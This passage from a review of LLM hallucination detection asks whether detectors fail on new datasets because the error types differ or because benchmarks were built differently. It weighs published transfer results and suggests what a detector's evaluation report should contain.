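A detector trained on type A may work on type B even though one trained on B fails on A. The limit from Ben-David and colleagues can't explain much of this asymmetry, because d and λ are the same in both directions. In the round-cloud model, the angle is also the same in both directions, but the AUROC also depends on how far the tested type lies from the sound answers. Transfer is therefore better towards whichever type is easier to detect.

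In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained probes that used only eight or nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B. They found a large asymmetry between trivia questions and biomedical ones.

| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Biomedical questions | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The probe trained on trivia scored higher on biomedical questions than on trivia, but still well below the 0.97 that a probe trained on biomedical questions scored.

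The results imply a cosine of about 0.57 from trivia to biomedical questions and 0.36 the other way. If distance were the only cause of the asymmetry, the two cosines would be equal. A single cosine of 0.47 would predict AUROCs of 0.82 from trivia to biomedical questions and 0.66 the other way, so the difference in difficulty could explain about two-thirds of the gap. The rest may come from the shapes of the clouds or from which neurons each probe used. The test changed the subject of the questions, so it doesn't show whether types of hallucination differ in the same way.

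A detector trained on obvious errors could also transfer less well than one trained on believable errors. If it trained on fabrications like MedHallu's quantum-guided knee operation, it could succeed by flagging outlandish words, which wouldn't help it catch an invented trial with an ordinary number of patients. A detector trained on believable inventions would have to rely on a subtler sign, and it would also catch outlandish fabrications if they share that sign.

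## Whether the failures come from error types or from benchmark construction

Detectors lose accuracy on new datasets, which probably contain different types of error, but the published evidence doesn't establish that the difference in type causes the loss. Some of the best-known detection scores depend heavily on how benchmark makers produced the wrong answers, though benchmark construction doesn't explain every failure.

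### The argument premise by premise

1. Detectors do worse on datasets they weren't trained on.
2. Those datasets contain different types of hallucination.
3. The datasets don't differ in any other way that would cause the loss.
4. So the difference in type causes the loss.

The first premise is well supported. The second is plausible but hard to check, because many benchmarks have only yes-or-no labels.

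The third premise is false for nearly every published test, because the datasets also differ in subject, format, origin and labelling rules. Format alone can matter a great deal, since the classifier that did nothing but recognise RAGTruth's business descriptions still succeeded.

The rival argument, that benchmark construction causes the failures, has the same weakness, because anyone making it must rule out error type as the cause. The two explanations predict different results only when a test varies either error type or benchmark construction and holds the other fixed.

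| What changes | If type is the cause | If construction is the cause | Closest published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | Large loss | Large loss | RAGTruth to SQuAD: AUROC 0.80 → 0.51 |
| Only the type | Large loss | Little loss | Wrong entities left out of training: F1 0.88 → 0.64 |
| Only the origin | Little loss | Large loss | Prewritten to generated answers on TruthfulQA: AUROC 0.48 |

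Most transfer tests belong in the first row, where both explanations predict failure. The low cosines Lee and colleagues found between datasets also fit both explanations. The examples in the other two rows suggest that error type and origin can each matter, although the error types may also have changed in the last row's example.

### How construction changes the type of error

Benchmark makers often plant errors because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label, according to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026). But the way they plant errors affects which types of error the benchmark contains. *HalluMix* (2025) makes its hallucinated summaries by pairing summaries with unrelated documents, so each error is an entire summary of the wrong text. Its question-answering examples are made by other methods, which vary by dataset. A detector that moves from the summaries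 to the question-answering examples therefore faces a different task, errors made in a different way and probably different types of error.

Benchmarks of genuine model errors can also overrepresent some error types. Belikova and Rykov give the example of PsiloQA, in which the model had to answer each question without the text it needed. This produces unsupported claims but presumably few misreadings, because the model has no text to misread.

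Construction can therefore change the mix of types, which then causes the loss. In that case, both explanations are correct.

### What survived a text-only control

*PARALLAX* provides the broadest evidence that benchmark construction inflates detection scores. The researchers tested 22 methods on six datasets using Llama 3.3 70B, then ran a few of the methods on 11 more models and two of the datasets. For four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a probe could score well by picking up the wording of the answers.

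To check for this, the researchers added a control that compares the words of the hallucinated and reference answers without using the model's activations. The table gives AUROCs for the control and three of the methods. SAPLMA uses one layer's activations, DRIFT uses the changes in activations between four upper layers, and activation variance measures how much activations vary across ten completions.

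| Dataset | Text control | SAPLMA | DRIFT | Activation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| RAGTruth | Not applicable | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The control uses the reference answer, and a wrong answer has to differ from the right one somehow, so a high score doesn't prove that the wrong answers share a telltale style. The published formula also gives only one value for each pair of answers, so it's unclear how the researchers used it to rank the two. A fairer control would use only the answer it was judging.

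A second run on HaluEval is better evidence. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 on answers with planted errors to 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. The benchmark stayed the same, so a change of subject can't easily explain the drop. But the model's own errors may have been of different types from the planted ones, and the paper doesn't classify them by type.

*PARALLAX* concludes that only SAPLMA and DRIFT consistently perform clearly above chance. Across the 12 models, both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, they averaged 0.71 and 0.67, about the same as the text control, so the TruthfulQA scores are weak evidence that they detect anything beyond wording.

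The HaluBench result is stronger, since both probes beat the control by 0.14 on Llama 3.3 70B. However, *PARALLAX* treats HaluBench as text that models generated freely, which is at least partly wrong. Patronus AI's *Hallucination Detection (Lynx)* lists HaluEval as one of HaluBench's six parts, and *HaluEval* (2023) instructed ChatGPT to write hallucinated samples.

The paper also states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table gives 0.78 for activation variance. It is therefore too early to conclude that activations carry no sign of natural errors in answers based on documents.

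A transfer test in the same paper doesn't settle whether the failures come from error types or benchmark construction. The researchers trained a DRIFT probe on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. They report that the probes transferred well between datasets with the same kind of construction and failed otherwise. But their example of good transfer, from HaluEval to HaluBench (0.73), is between datasets they classed as different kinds. It may have worked because HaluBench contains HaluEval questions. All the other transfers scored between 0.31 and 0.60. Three of the six probes scored below 0.5 even on their own dataset, so they had learned nothing that could transfer.

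The best evidence in *PARALLAX* that the failures come from error types is the score of 0.27 for activation variance on TruthfulQA. *PARALLAX* explains that TruthfulQA's errors are common myths, which a model repeats confidently, so its activations vary little. Wrong guesses should make them vary more. This explanation fits Tan and colleagues' finding that semantic entropy fails on errors a model repeats.

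But the method is a trained probe, which should have learned that low variance signals an error on this dataset. The reversal could instead come from how the researchers split the data. TruthfulQA supplies one true and one false answer to each question. Suppose activations vary in much the same way for both, and one answer is in the training set while the other is in the test set. The probe would then tend to give the test answer its partner's label, which is always wrong because the two have opposite labels. The paper describes balancing the split by label but doesn't mention keeping pairs together, so the score could come from either the type of error or the pairing of answers.

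### From planted errors to real ones in peer reviews

HalluPeer tests whether detectors still work when the source of the data changes but the subject stays the same. Lin and colleagues had Qwen3-32B plant errors in human-written reviews of AI papers, then fine-tuned detectors on the results. A detector trained on Qwen's errors lost only 0.01 to 0.02 of F1, on average, on errors that Mistral planted, and did slightly better on Llama's. Moving between two conferences also made little difference.

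A language model had rewritten every false sentence in those tests, so the detectors may have learned to spot machine editing. To test them on real errors, two experts checked 1,161 unaltered reviews from the NeurIPS conference against the papers under review and found hallucinations in 20 of them (1.7%). The fine-tuned detectors had been trained only on planted errors from a different conference.

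| Detector | Real errors found (of 20) | Other reviews flagged (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, not fine-tuned | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, not fine-tuned | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, not fine-tuned | 17 | 3 | 85% |

A detector that recognised only machine editing would have flagged reviews with real errors about as often as other reviews. At the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B's flagging rate of 22%, such a detector would have found four or five of the 20 real errors. Qwen3-32B found all 20, which is good evidence that it could detect more than traces of editing.

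This result is much weaker evidence that training on planted errors taught the detector to find real ones, because the same model found 19 of the 20 real errors without fine-tuning. The clearest benefit of training was 85 fewer false alarms. With only 20 errors, the fine-tuned detector's true recall could also be as low as about 83%.

On planted errors in reviews from the same conference, this detector had a recall of 85% and a false-alarm rate of about 13%. Both rates were higher on the real reviews, as would happen if the detector were simply flagging more of everything. The ordinary reviews also differed between the two tests, because Lin and colleagues had planted errors only in reviews that agreed with the conference's own summary of the reviewers' views, while the real test included all kinds. Some false alarms came from reviews that repeated exaggerated claims from the paper under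 review.

This result counts against the idea that a detector always fails when errors come from a new source. It can't show whether a detector would fail on a new type of error, because the training data covered nine types and the 20 real errors weren't broken down by type. The errors also came from human reviewers, not from a language model answering questions. For example, a separate check of flagged reviews found a reviewer who wrote that a system used the model Phi-3 when the paper had used Phi-2.

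### Types defined by position

Marín offers evidence for both explanations. The study defines three types of hallucination by where an answer's sentence embedding lies and predicts which a detector can find from position alone.

| Marín's type | Position of the answer | Example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | Closer to the question than to the source text | An answer that ignores the supplied document | Detectable with the source |
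| Confabulation, meaning content foreign to the question | Outside the region of plausible answers | An invented institution | Detectable |
| Factual error within the frame | Inside that region | The wrong capital city | Not detectable |

Each of these types can include both fabrication and misattribution. For example, an invented trial could fall inside the plausible region if it is described in ordinary medical language, and a false mechanism could fall outside it if it is borrowed from another field.

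Marín measures unfaithfulness by dividing the answer's angular distance from the question by its angular distance from the source. A ratio above 1 means the answer is closer to the source than to the question. On HaluEval, correct answers averaged 1.18 and hallucinated ones 0.91, and the ratio had an average AUROC of 0.81. Plain similarity between question and answer did better, at 0.94.

#### Human-written errors

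Marín had one person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory, to get false answers that no model had written. The questions covered nine subjects, including medicine, finance and programming. Marín also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for false answers to the same questions. The table shows how often the correct answer was closer to the question than the false answer was. Guessing would give 50%.

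| Embedding model | Human-written errors | Claude's errors | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 69% | 73% | 95% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 78% | 76% | 97% |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 72% | 73% | 97% |
| gte-small | 69% | 74% | 88% |

Marín concludes that a method scoring 95% on HaluEval is probably detecting traces of the instruction to write something false. But Claude wrote under a similar instruction, and its errors were about as hard to detect as the human ones, so the instruction alone can't explain the gap.

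HaluEval also has different questions and text written by an older model, and its wrong answers lie much further from the correct ones in embedding space. The type of error may differ too, since Marín uses HaluEval to represent unfaithfulness in one test and compares it with confabulations in this one. Either error type or benchmark construction could therefore explain the drop from 88–97% to 69–78%.

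The comparison between human-written and Claude-written errors is cleaner because both sets use the same questions. It suggests that who wrote the error makes little difference to how well this method works. But neither set contains errors that a model made while trying to answer correctly.

#### Code and explanations

Detection of the human-written errors varied much more by subject. It was 57% in "template" subjects, where answers follow a fixed structure, and 88% in "declarative" ones, where they explain how something works. A writer asked about GROUP BY, a database command that groups rows, might describe splitting a query between machines. That wrong answer has the same structure and much the same vocabulary as a correct one. A false explanation, such as Marín's CRISPR-Cas9 example, is more likely to use terms from outside the subject.

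One person wrote all these errors in the same way, so differences in how they were produced can't explain the gap. The difference between fabrication and misattribution can't easily explain it either, because a false account of a database command and a false biological mechanism are both misattributions. The subject and the way the answer goes wrong changed together, so either could be the cause. The 57% figure matches 37 out of 65, and the two programming sets contain 65 questions, so the comparison may be mainly between code and other subjects.

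#### Other datasets

Marín also tested a score that needs no source text. It measures how closely a new answer follows the average direction from questions to their correct answers. The score beat an entailment classifier by 0.24 in AUROC on 900 claims from ExpertQA, which specialists had checked, but trailed it by 0.13 on 102 sentences from WikiBio, a set of biographies by GPT-3.

Marín attributes the result to error type, saying that ExpertQA's errors mostly bring in foreign content, while WikiBio also contains many small substitutions, such as a wrong detail in an otherwise normal sentence. But Marín doesn't report labelling the errors by type, and the two datasets also differ in subject, text length and labelling rules. Benchmark construction could therefore produce the same result.

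Marín uses TruthfulQA's 817 pairs of answers to test errors within the frame.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 0.311 |
| Similarity to the question | 0.365 |
| Direction score, tested on held-out pairs | 0.535 |
| Classifier trained on the embeddings | 0.731 |

The direction score was near chance, as Marín had predicted, but the entailment classifier's AUROC was 0.311. Reversing its scores would give 0.69, so the classifier does separate true answers from false ones, though it favours the false ones. Marín attributes this to style, because TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be longer and more cautious, while the false ones are short and direct. If so, the reversal comes from how the benchmark's makers wrote the answers. The classifier might also favour the false answers because they are plausible misconceptions, in which case the error type would be a cause. Rewriting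 both sets of answers to match in length and caution would show whether style causes the reversal.

Marín likewise attributes the trained classifier's score of 0.731 on TruthfulQA to writing style. The classifier used only the text, yet it scored close to the 0.75 that *PARALLAX* reports for SAPLMA on the same dataset. Much of SAPLMA's success on TruthfulQA could therefore come from style too.

The human-written set is small, and all its false answers come from one English speaker with particular habits of guessing. Four of the nine subjects have fewer than 15 questions. The results show that HaluEval scores can be poor predictors of how well a detector catches harder errors, but they are too limited to estimate how well a detector would work in ordinary use.

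### Two proposed types that did not separate

If types of hallucination had clearly different geometry, researchers should be able to induce them one at a time and tell them apart. Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tried this with GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. The three proposed types are defined by the positions of individual tokens, not of whole answers.

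| Proposed failure | Example prompt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, when the context is weak | "The" | Generic words near the centre of the space |
| Commitment to the wrong meaning | "The bank announced record levels of" | Words that fit one meaning well, but the wrong one |
| Gap in coverage | "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" | Words that fit no familiar group |

Korun wrote 15 prompts of each kind, had the model continue each by 60 tokens, and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. Korun then measured the length of each token's vector and how closely the vector matched clusters of related tokens. Drift and wrong meaning were statistically distinguishable in at most three of the 20 runs on any measure.

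Coverage gaps stood out only by vector length. In the model's fixed vocabulary vectors, their lengths differed from those of wrong-meaning cases in 18 runs and from those of drift cases in 13, or in 14 and 11 after correction for multiple comparisons. In the last layer's activations, coverage gaps had the shortest vectors in 19 runs, but the differences were statistically significant in only three or four.

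Even this separation may come from the prompts. The coverage-gap prompts contain rare or invented terms, which lead the model to continue with rarer words, and rarer words had longer vocabulary vectors. Either rare words in the prompts or a real difference between failures would produce the longer vectors, a problem Korun acknowledges.

Korun also didn't check whether the continuations were hallucinations of the intended type. After the prompt about the bank, for example, GPT-2 wrote "deposits", which is sensible. The study may therefore have failed to separate drift from wrong meaning because the two have similar geometry, or because the prompts didn't produce two different kinds of error. Larger models or other measures might still separate them. The study is a good reason not to assume that a clearly defined type has its own geometric signature, but it doesn't test whether fabrication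 and misattribution differ.

The experiment also shows how easily a researcher could find types that aren't there. Tokens from the same continuation tend to resemble each other, so 900 tokens from 15 prompts aren't 900 independent observations. When Korun treated the activations as independent, significant differences appeared 4 to 16 times as often. On one measure, wrong meaning and coverage gaps seemed to differ in 80% of runs, compared with 5% when each prompt counted once.

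## Detectors that carry over and training on several types

Some detectors keep most of their accuracy on new data. The best example is a probe trained to flag wrong names, dates and citations, which also flagged wrong answers to maths problems. Most of the other good results come from tests that changed the questions but may not have changed the type of error. Researchers have also trained one detector on many types and given each type its own judge. This helps with some types but does little for others.

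### From wrong names and dates to wrong maths

Obeso and colleagues labelled each token in long answers about research topics, famous people, citations and court cases. A model with web search checked the names, dates and references, and if it found no support for one, every token in it counted as an error.

Often only part of an item is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last digits, so a probe trained to flag every token in the item would also learn to flag "born in". The training therefore shifts gradually from scoring every token to scoring only the highest-scoring token in each item. If an item's tokens score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the item scores 0.9. The labels are noisy, since the labelling system caught 81% of 904 errors planted in Wikipedia passages and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

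The probes were trained on these long answers and on trivia questions, but not on maths. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The LoRA probe is trained together with small add-on weights inside the model.

| Test data | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Long medical answers | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Maths problems | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

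The medical test mainly changes the subject, since the probe still has to detect wrong names and dates. The maths test also changes the type of error, because an algebra mistake involves no invented person or citation. The linear probe scored almost as well on the maths test as on the data it was trained for. It also did well on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 0.845, although semantic entropy reached 0.852 there without any training.

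This is good evidence that a probe can learn something broader than the errors it was shown. It is weaker evidence about fabrication, because the training labels also cover real things in the wrong place, such as a real date attached to the wrong person. The maths result may also depend partly on length. Each solution gets the score of its highest-scoring token, and a longer solution has more chances of a high score, so the probe would do better if wrong solutions tended to be longer. The results include no probe trained on maths, so it is unknown how much performance is lost by training on a different type of error.

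Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many errors link real things wrongly, which leaves no single item to mark. One example is the claim that aspirin blocks calcium channels. The maths result makes it plausible that the probe would catch some of these errors, but doesn't test this.

The probes also work on text by other models, with the small losses described earlier. A probe for Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on Llama's answers as on Mistral's own. These tests all involved wrong names, dates and citations, so they don't show whether probes transfer between types of hallucination. Answer length mattered more than which model wrote the text. On long answers, probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, probes trained on long ones scored less than 0.05 lower than those trained on short ones.

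Even the LoRA probes caught only about 70% of the errors in long answers at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the sound items. A system that used such a probe to decide when not to answer would have to withhold about half of its correct answers to reduce hallucinations meaningfully.

### Signals chosen because they transfer

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) converts the activations at each layer of a model into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last, and computes their entropy, which is low when one word is far more likely than the rest. It does this three times per layer, for the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the running total of both. A model with 28 layers thus yields 84 numbers, which go to a small classifier.

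The classifier was trained on one of four question sets and tested on each of the others. ICR Probe, an earlier detector, tracks how each layer changes the activations.

| Detector | AUROC, same question set | AUROC, different question set | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 | 0.059 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.087 |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 | 0.100 |

TriLens's performance drops less than that of the other detectors when it is trained on one question set and tested on another, but most of its lead is already there when the set stays the same. It beats SAPLMA by 0.13 on the same set and by 0.17 on different sets.

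The test applied detectors across four question sets, all with short answers and none labeled by type of error, so it didn't test whether they carry over between known error types. The wrong answers may also share an origin. Yang and colleagues describe the wrong text as forced on the model, and in HaluEval, one of the four sets, ChatGPT wrote it. The detector may therefore be picking up the model's uncertainty when the model reads an answer it wouldn't have given. That signal could work across these datasets without working on the model's own errors.

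*CHORD* tested detection across a bigger change of task. Its detector splits a model's activations into blocks, each covering one layer, one token and one section of the list of numbers that represents that token at that layer. It learns from how the blocks relate, including how far apart they are and how similar their contents are. For each of eight models, the researchers trained the detector on six benchmarks and tested it on a seventh, holding out each benchmark in turn. Its average AUROC was 0.780, compared with 0.637 to 0.680 for ordinary trained detectors and 0.715 for the best method that needs no training.

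The seven benchmarks include factual questions, maths, code and tool use. A faulty program is a different kind of error from a false fact, so this test probably measured transfer between types to some extent. But the labels record only whether an answer was right, and the detector was trained on six varied benchmarks, so the seventh may have contained few unfamiliar errors. Code was the hardest, with an AUROC of 0.70 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.83 for tool use. The results again include no detector trained on the held-out benchmark for comparison.

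CHORD's main experiment kept the benchmark the same and moved the detector to a new family of models. CHORD averaged 0.804, while ordinary trained detectors fell to about 0.50–0.52. Changing the model can therefore lower performance more than changing the benchmark when a detector uses the new model's activations. The researchers warn that they didn't test a new model and a new benchmark together.

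### Watching the model under questioning

SpikeScore, the method in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, measures sudden reversals in a probe's scores over a conversation. After the model answers a question, a script sends follow-up questions until there are 20 answers in all. A SAPLMA probe gives each answer a score S, and SpikeScore is the largest value of |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|, which measures how sharply the scores bend at answer k. If three successive scores are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the value at the middle one is |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.2.

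If every score is 0.9, SpikeScore is 0. The method could therefore miss a false claim that the model repeats consistently, as semantic entropy does.

Each detector was trained on one dataset and tested on the other five, although the paper calls this test "leave-one-out". SpikeScore averaged 0.747 to 0.787 across four models, compared with 0.57 to 0.58 for the SAPLMA probe alone and 0.74 to 0.75 for ICR Probe. On the smallest model, SpikeScore led ICR Probe by only 0.001.

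One of these tests roughly reverses Obeso and colleagues' maths test. When the SAPLMA probe was trained only on maths problems, SpikeScore reached 0.80 on the other five datasets for Llama 3.1 8B, while the probe alone reached 0.60. Four of those five datasets contain no maths problems. The result suggests that detection can transfer from reasoning errors to factual ones, though the datasets have no type labels to confirm it.

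Much of this success doesn't depend on training. SpikeScore averaged 0.786 with the probe and 0.716 on the same model when perplexity replaced the probe. A signal that needs few labelled errors is less likely to become specific to one type of hallucination.

The paper also derives a lower bound on how well the score separates the two kinds of answer. Let m be the average SpikeScore of sound answers.

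1. Hallucinations average more than 2m, so the difference between a random hallucination and a random sound answer averages more than m.
2. The standard deviation is at most 0.2m for sound answers and 2.5 times that, or 0.5m, for hallucinations. The variance of the difference is therefore at most 0.04m² + 0.25m² = 0.29m².
3. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far below its average, the difference is positive at least 1/(1 + 0.29) = 77.5% of the time.

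That probability is the AUROC. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which the researchers measured these conditions, three of the six AUROCs were below 0.775, so the conditions can't hold for every test set. They also don't guarantee that a detector will work on a new type of error.

In another test, the probe was trained only on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and SpikeScore reached 0.76 to 0.85 on answers based on passages retrieved from RAGTruth. The models wrote new answers for this test, so RAGTruth's labels for conflicts and baseless additions don't apply to them. The method requires 19 extra answers for every answer checked.

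### One detector trained on eleven types

A detector trained on every expected type of hallucination doesn't have to transfer from one type to another. *HAD* used GPT-4o to alter correct outputs so that they contained 11 types of error, using a definition and three examples of each. It then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on about 90,000 examples to name the type of error, mark its location and correct it. On a test set made the same way and checked by people, the 14-billion-parameter version distinguished hallucinated outputs from correct ones with 89% accuracy.

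The table gives F1 for naming the type correctly, which is stricter than just flagging the output. The last column shows the scores with passages retrieved from Wikipedia added.

| Type in HAD | Closest of the four types | F1 | F1 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entity | Fabrication | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Unverifiable claim about a real entity | Fabrication | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Wrong single fact | Misattribution | 0.36 | 0.38 |
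| Facts confused or wrongly connected | Misattribution | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Omission from a supplied text | Incomplete information | 0.71 | Not reported |
| Different task from the one requested | Misinterpretation | 0.63 | Not reported |

(The paper also reports that the model named the right category for 83% of the test set, but its results by type imply 76%.)

The paper attributes the low scores on false facts to the model's limited knowledge. A shortage of training examples can't explain them, because each factual type had about 9,000, more than any other group, while incoherent text scored 0.90 with about 2,500. Adding a type to the training data helps only if the detector has the information to recognise it. Detectors that rely on a single signal have blind spots for the same reason.

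The result for omissions is more encouraging. *MedHallu*'s judge did badly on incomplete answers, whereas this detector was trained explicitly on omissions and had a source text to compare with the output.

The detector can mark only one error per output, and all the errors in its training data were planted. On FaithBench, which tests for hallucinations in summaries by recent models, its balanced accuracy was 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of sound answers passed. A version that answered only yes or no scored 58%, but it did worse than the first version on a test of factual errors. The researchers didn't leave any type out of training, so the results don't show how well the detector would do on a type outside the eleven it was trained on.

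Training one detector on several question sets can reduce its performance only slightly. A single TriLens classifier trained on all four sets scored about 0.014 lower on average than four separate ones, and HaluCheck's joint training also avoided its worst failures. But neither experiment pooled data from known types of hallucination.

### A separate judge for each type

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked a separate yes-or-no question, with its own definition, for each of five types of hallucination. They tested five decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and compared them with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model. The table gives balanced accuracy. The cascade, explained below, combines three decision models.

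| Type | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of known facts | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Fabricated or unsupported facts | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| Conflict with a supplied text, or no support in it | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Contradiction within the answer | 73% | 77% | 73% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 71% | 79% | 72% |

The best decision model varied with the type of hallucination. GPT-6 Luna was best on fabrication but scored only 64% on errors against a supplied text, while pplx was best on the other four types. Decision models cost 0.5% to 10% as much as GPT-6 Sol, so running several is affordable.

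False alarms add up when several judges check each answer. If five judges each wrongly flag 10% of sound answers, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will flag 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of sound answers. Some judges have much higher false alarm rates; one decision model, jev, wrongly flagged a failure to follow instructions in 56% of the answers without one.

Detectors with equal accuracy can also make opposite kinds of mistakes. In tests for errors against a supplied text, pplx missed 31.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the other answers, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

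The study also compared how well judges detect fabrications and contradictions from two sources. On *HAD*'s test set, where GPT-4o planted the errors, all six judges scored 12 to 18 points higher on fabrications than on contradictions. On FAVABench, which contains errors that models made themselves, there was no consistent gap. For pplx, the difference was 17.9 points on *HAD*'s test set and −1.4 on FAVABench. Fabrications may therefore seem easier to catch partly because of how people produce test examples. The sources also differ in other ways, and Liu and colleagues warn against attributing differences between their tasks to type alone.

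### Combining signals and re-fitting probes

In a cascade, the most accurate model classifies most cases and passes those with its least confident classifications to a second model, which can pass some to a third. On the first three types in the table, this raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single model, at 1% to 3% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. It added 0.7 points on instructions and nothing on internal contradictions. The researchers used the test answers to choose how many cases to pass on, but using separate answers instead reduced accuracy by at most about half a point. Majority voting did worse than the best single model on three of the five types, because two weaker models could outvote the best one.

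These judges all work from the same text, so they can miss the same errors. Adding a different source of information can help more. Retrieved passages nearly doubled *HAD*'s F1 on wrongly connected facts, though they barely helped with wrong single facts. Combining TriLens's three readings instead of using only the running total raised its average AUROC from 0.868 to 0.909. Retrieval requires a search for every answer, and TriLens requires access to the model's internals.

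A remedy that takes less work is to re-fit an existing probe on a few labelled examples of the missed type. One way is to choose weights w that minimise the error on those examples plus λ‖w − w₀‖², where w₀ is the old weights. A large λ keeps w close to w₀, while a small one lets the probe fit the new examples more closely, including their accidental features.

When Lee and colleagues adapted a probe using 500 examples, it still performed much worse than fully trained probes. But their test changed the dataset, not the type of hallucination, so it doesn't show how many examples a probe would need to adapt to a new type.

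Natural examples of a rare type can also take a lot of work to collect. If fabrications made up the same share of errors as in *MedHallu*, a team would have to sort more than 20,000 wrong answers to find 100 fabrications. Planting examples would be quicker, but the probe might then learn to recognize signs that an example was planted.

### What a detector's report should contain

A useful report would give the results and number of examples for each type of error, how the examples arose, and what happens when training leaves a type out. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting missed errors and false alarms separately for each type, since the better detector depends on which mistake does more harm. Here is how such a report might look for a medical detector, with made-up numbers.

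| Type | Wrong answers tested | Origin | Missed | AUROC, all types in training | AUROC, this type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trials | 400 | Model's own errors | 15% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False mechanisms | 400 | Model's own errors | 30% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Incomplete answers | 400 | Model's own errors | 55% | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The report would also include how often the detector wrongly flagged sound answers, say 8% of 1,000. If the table had to include both natural and planted errors, they would need separate rows.

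The number of errors of each type shows how precise each result is, but users also need to know how common each type is in their own setting. This detector misses 33% of errors when the three types are equally common, but would miss 20.5% if invented trials made up 80% of errors and the other two types 10% each.

If both versions of the detector train on the same number of examples, the last two columns show whether a low score comes from poor transfer or from a type that is hard to detect. Leaving invented trials out of training lowers the score on them by 0.20, so this detector needs examples of them. Leaving out incomplete answers lowers the score on them by only 0.02, but that score is low either way, so the detector probably needs another signal.
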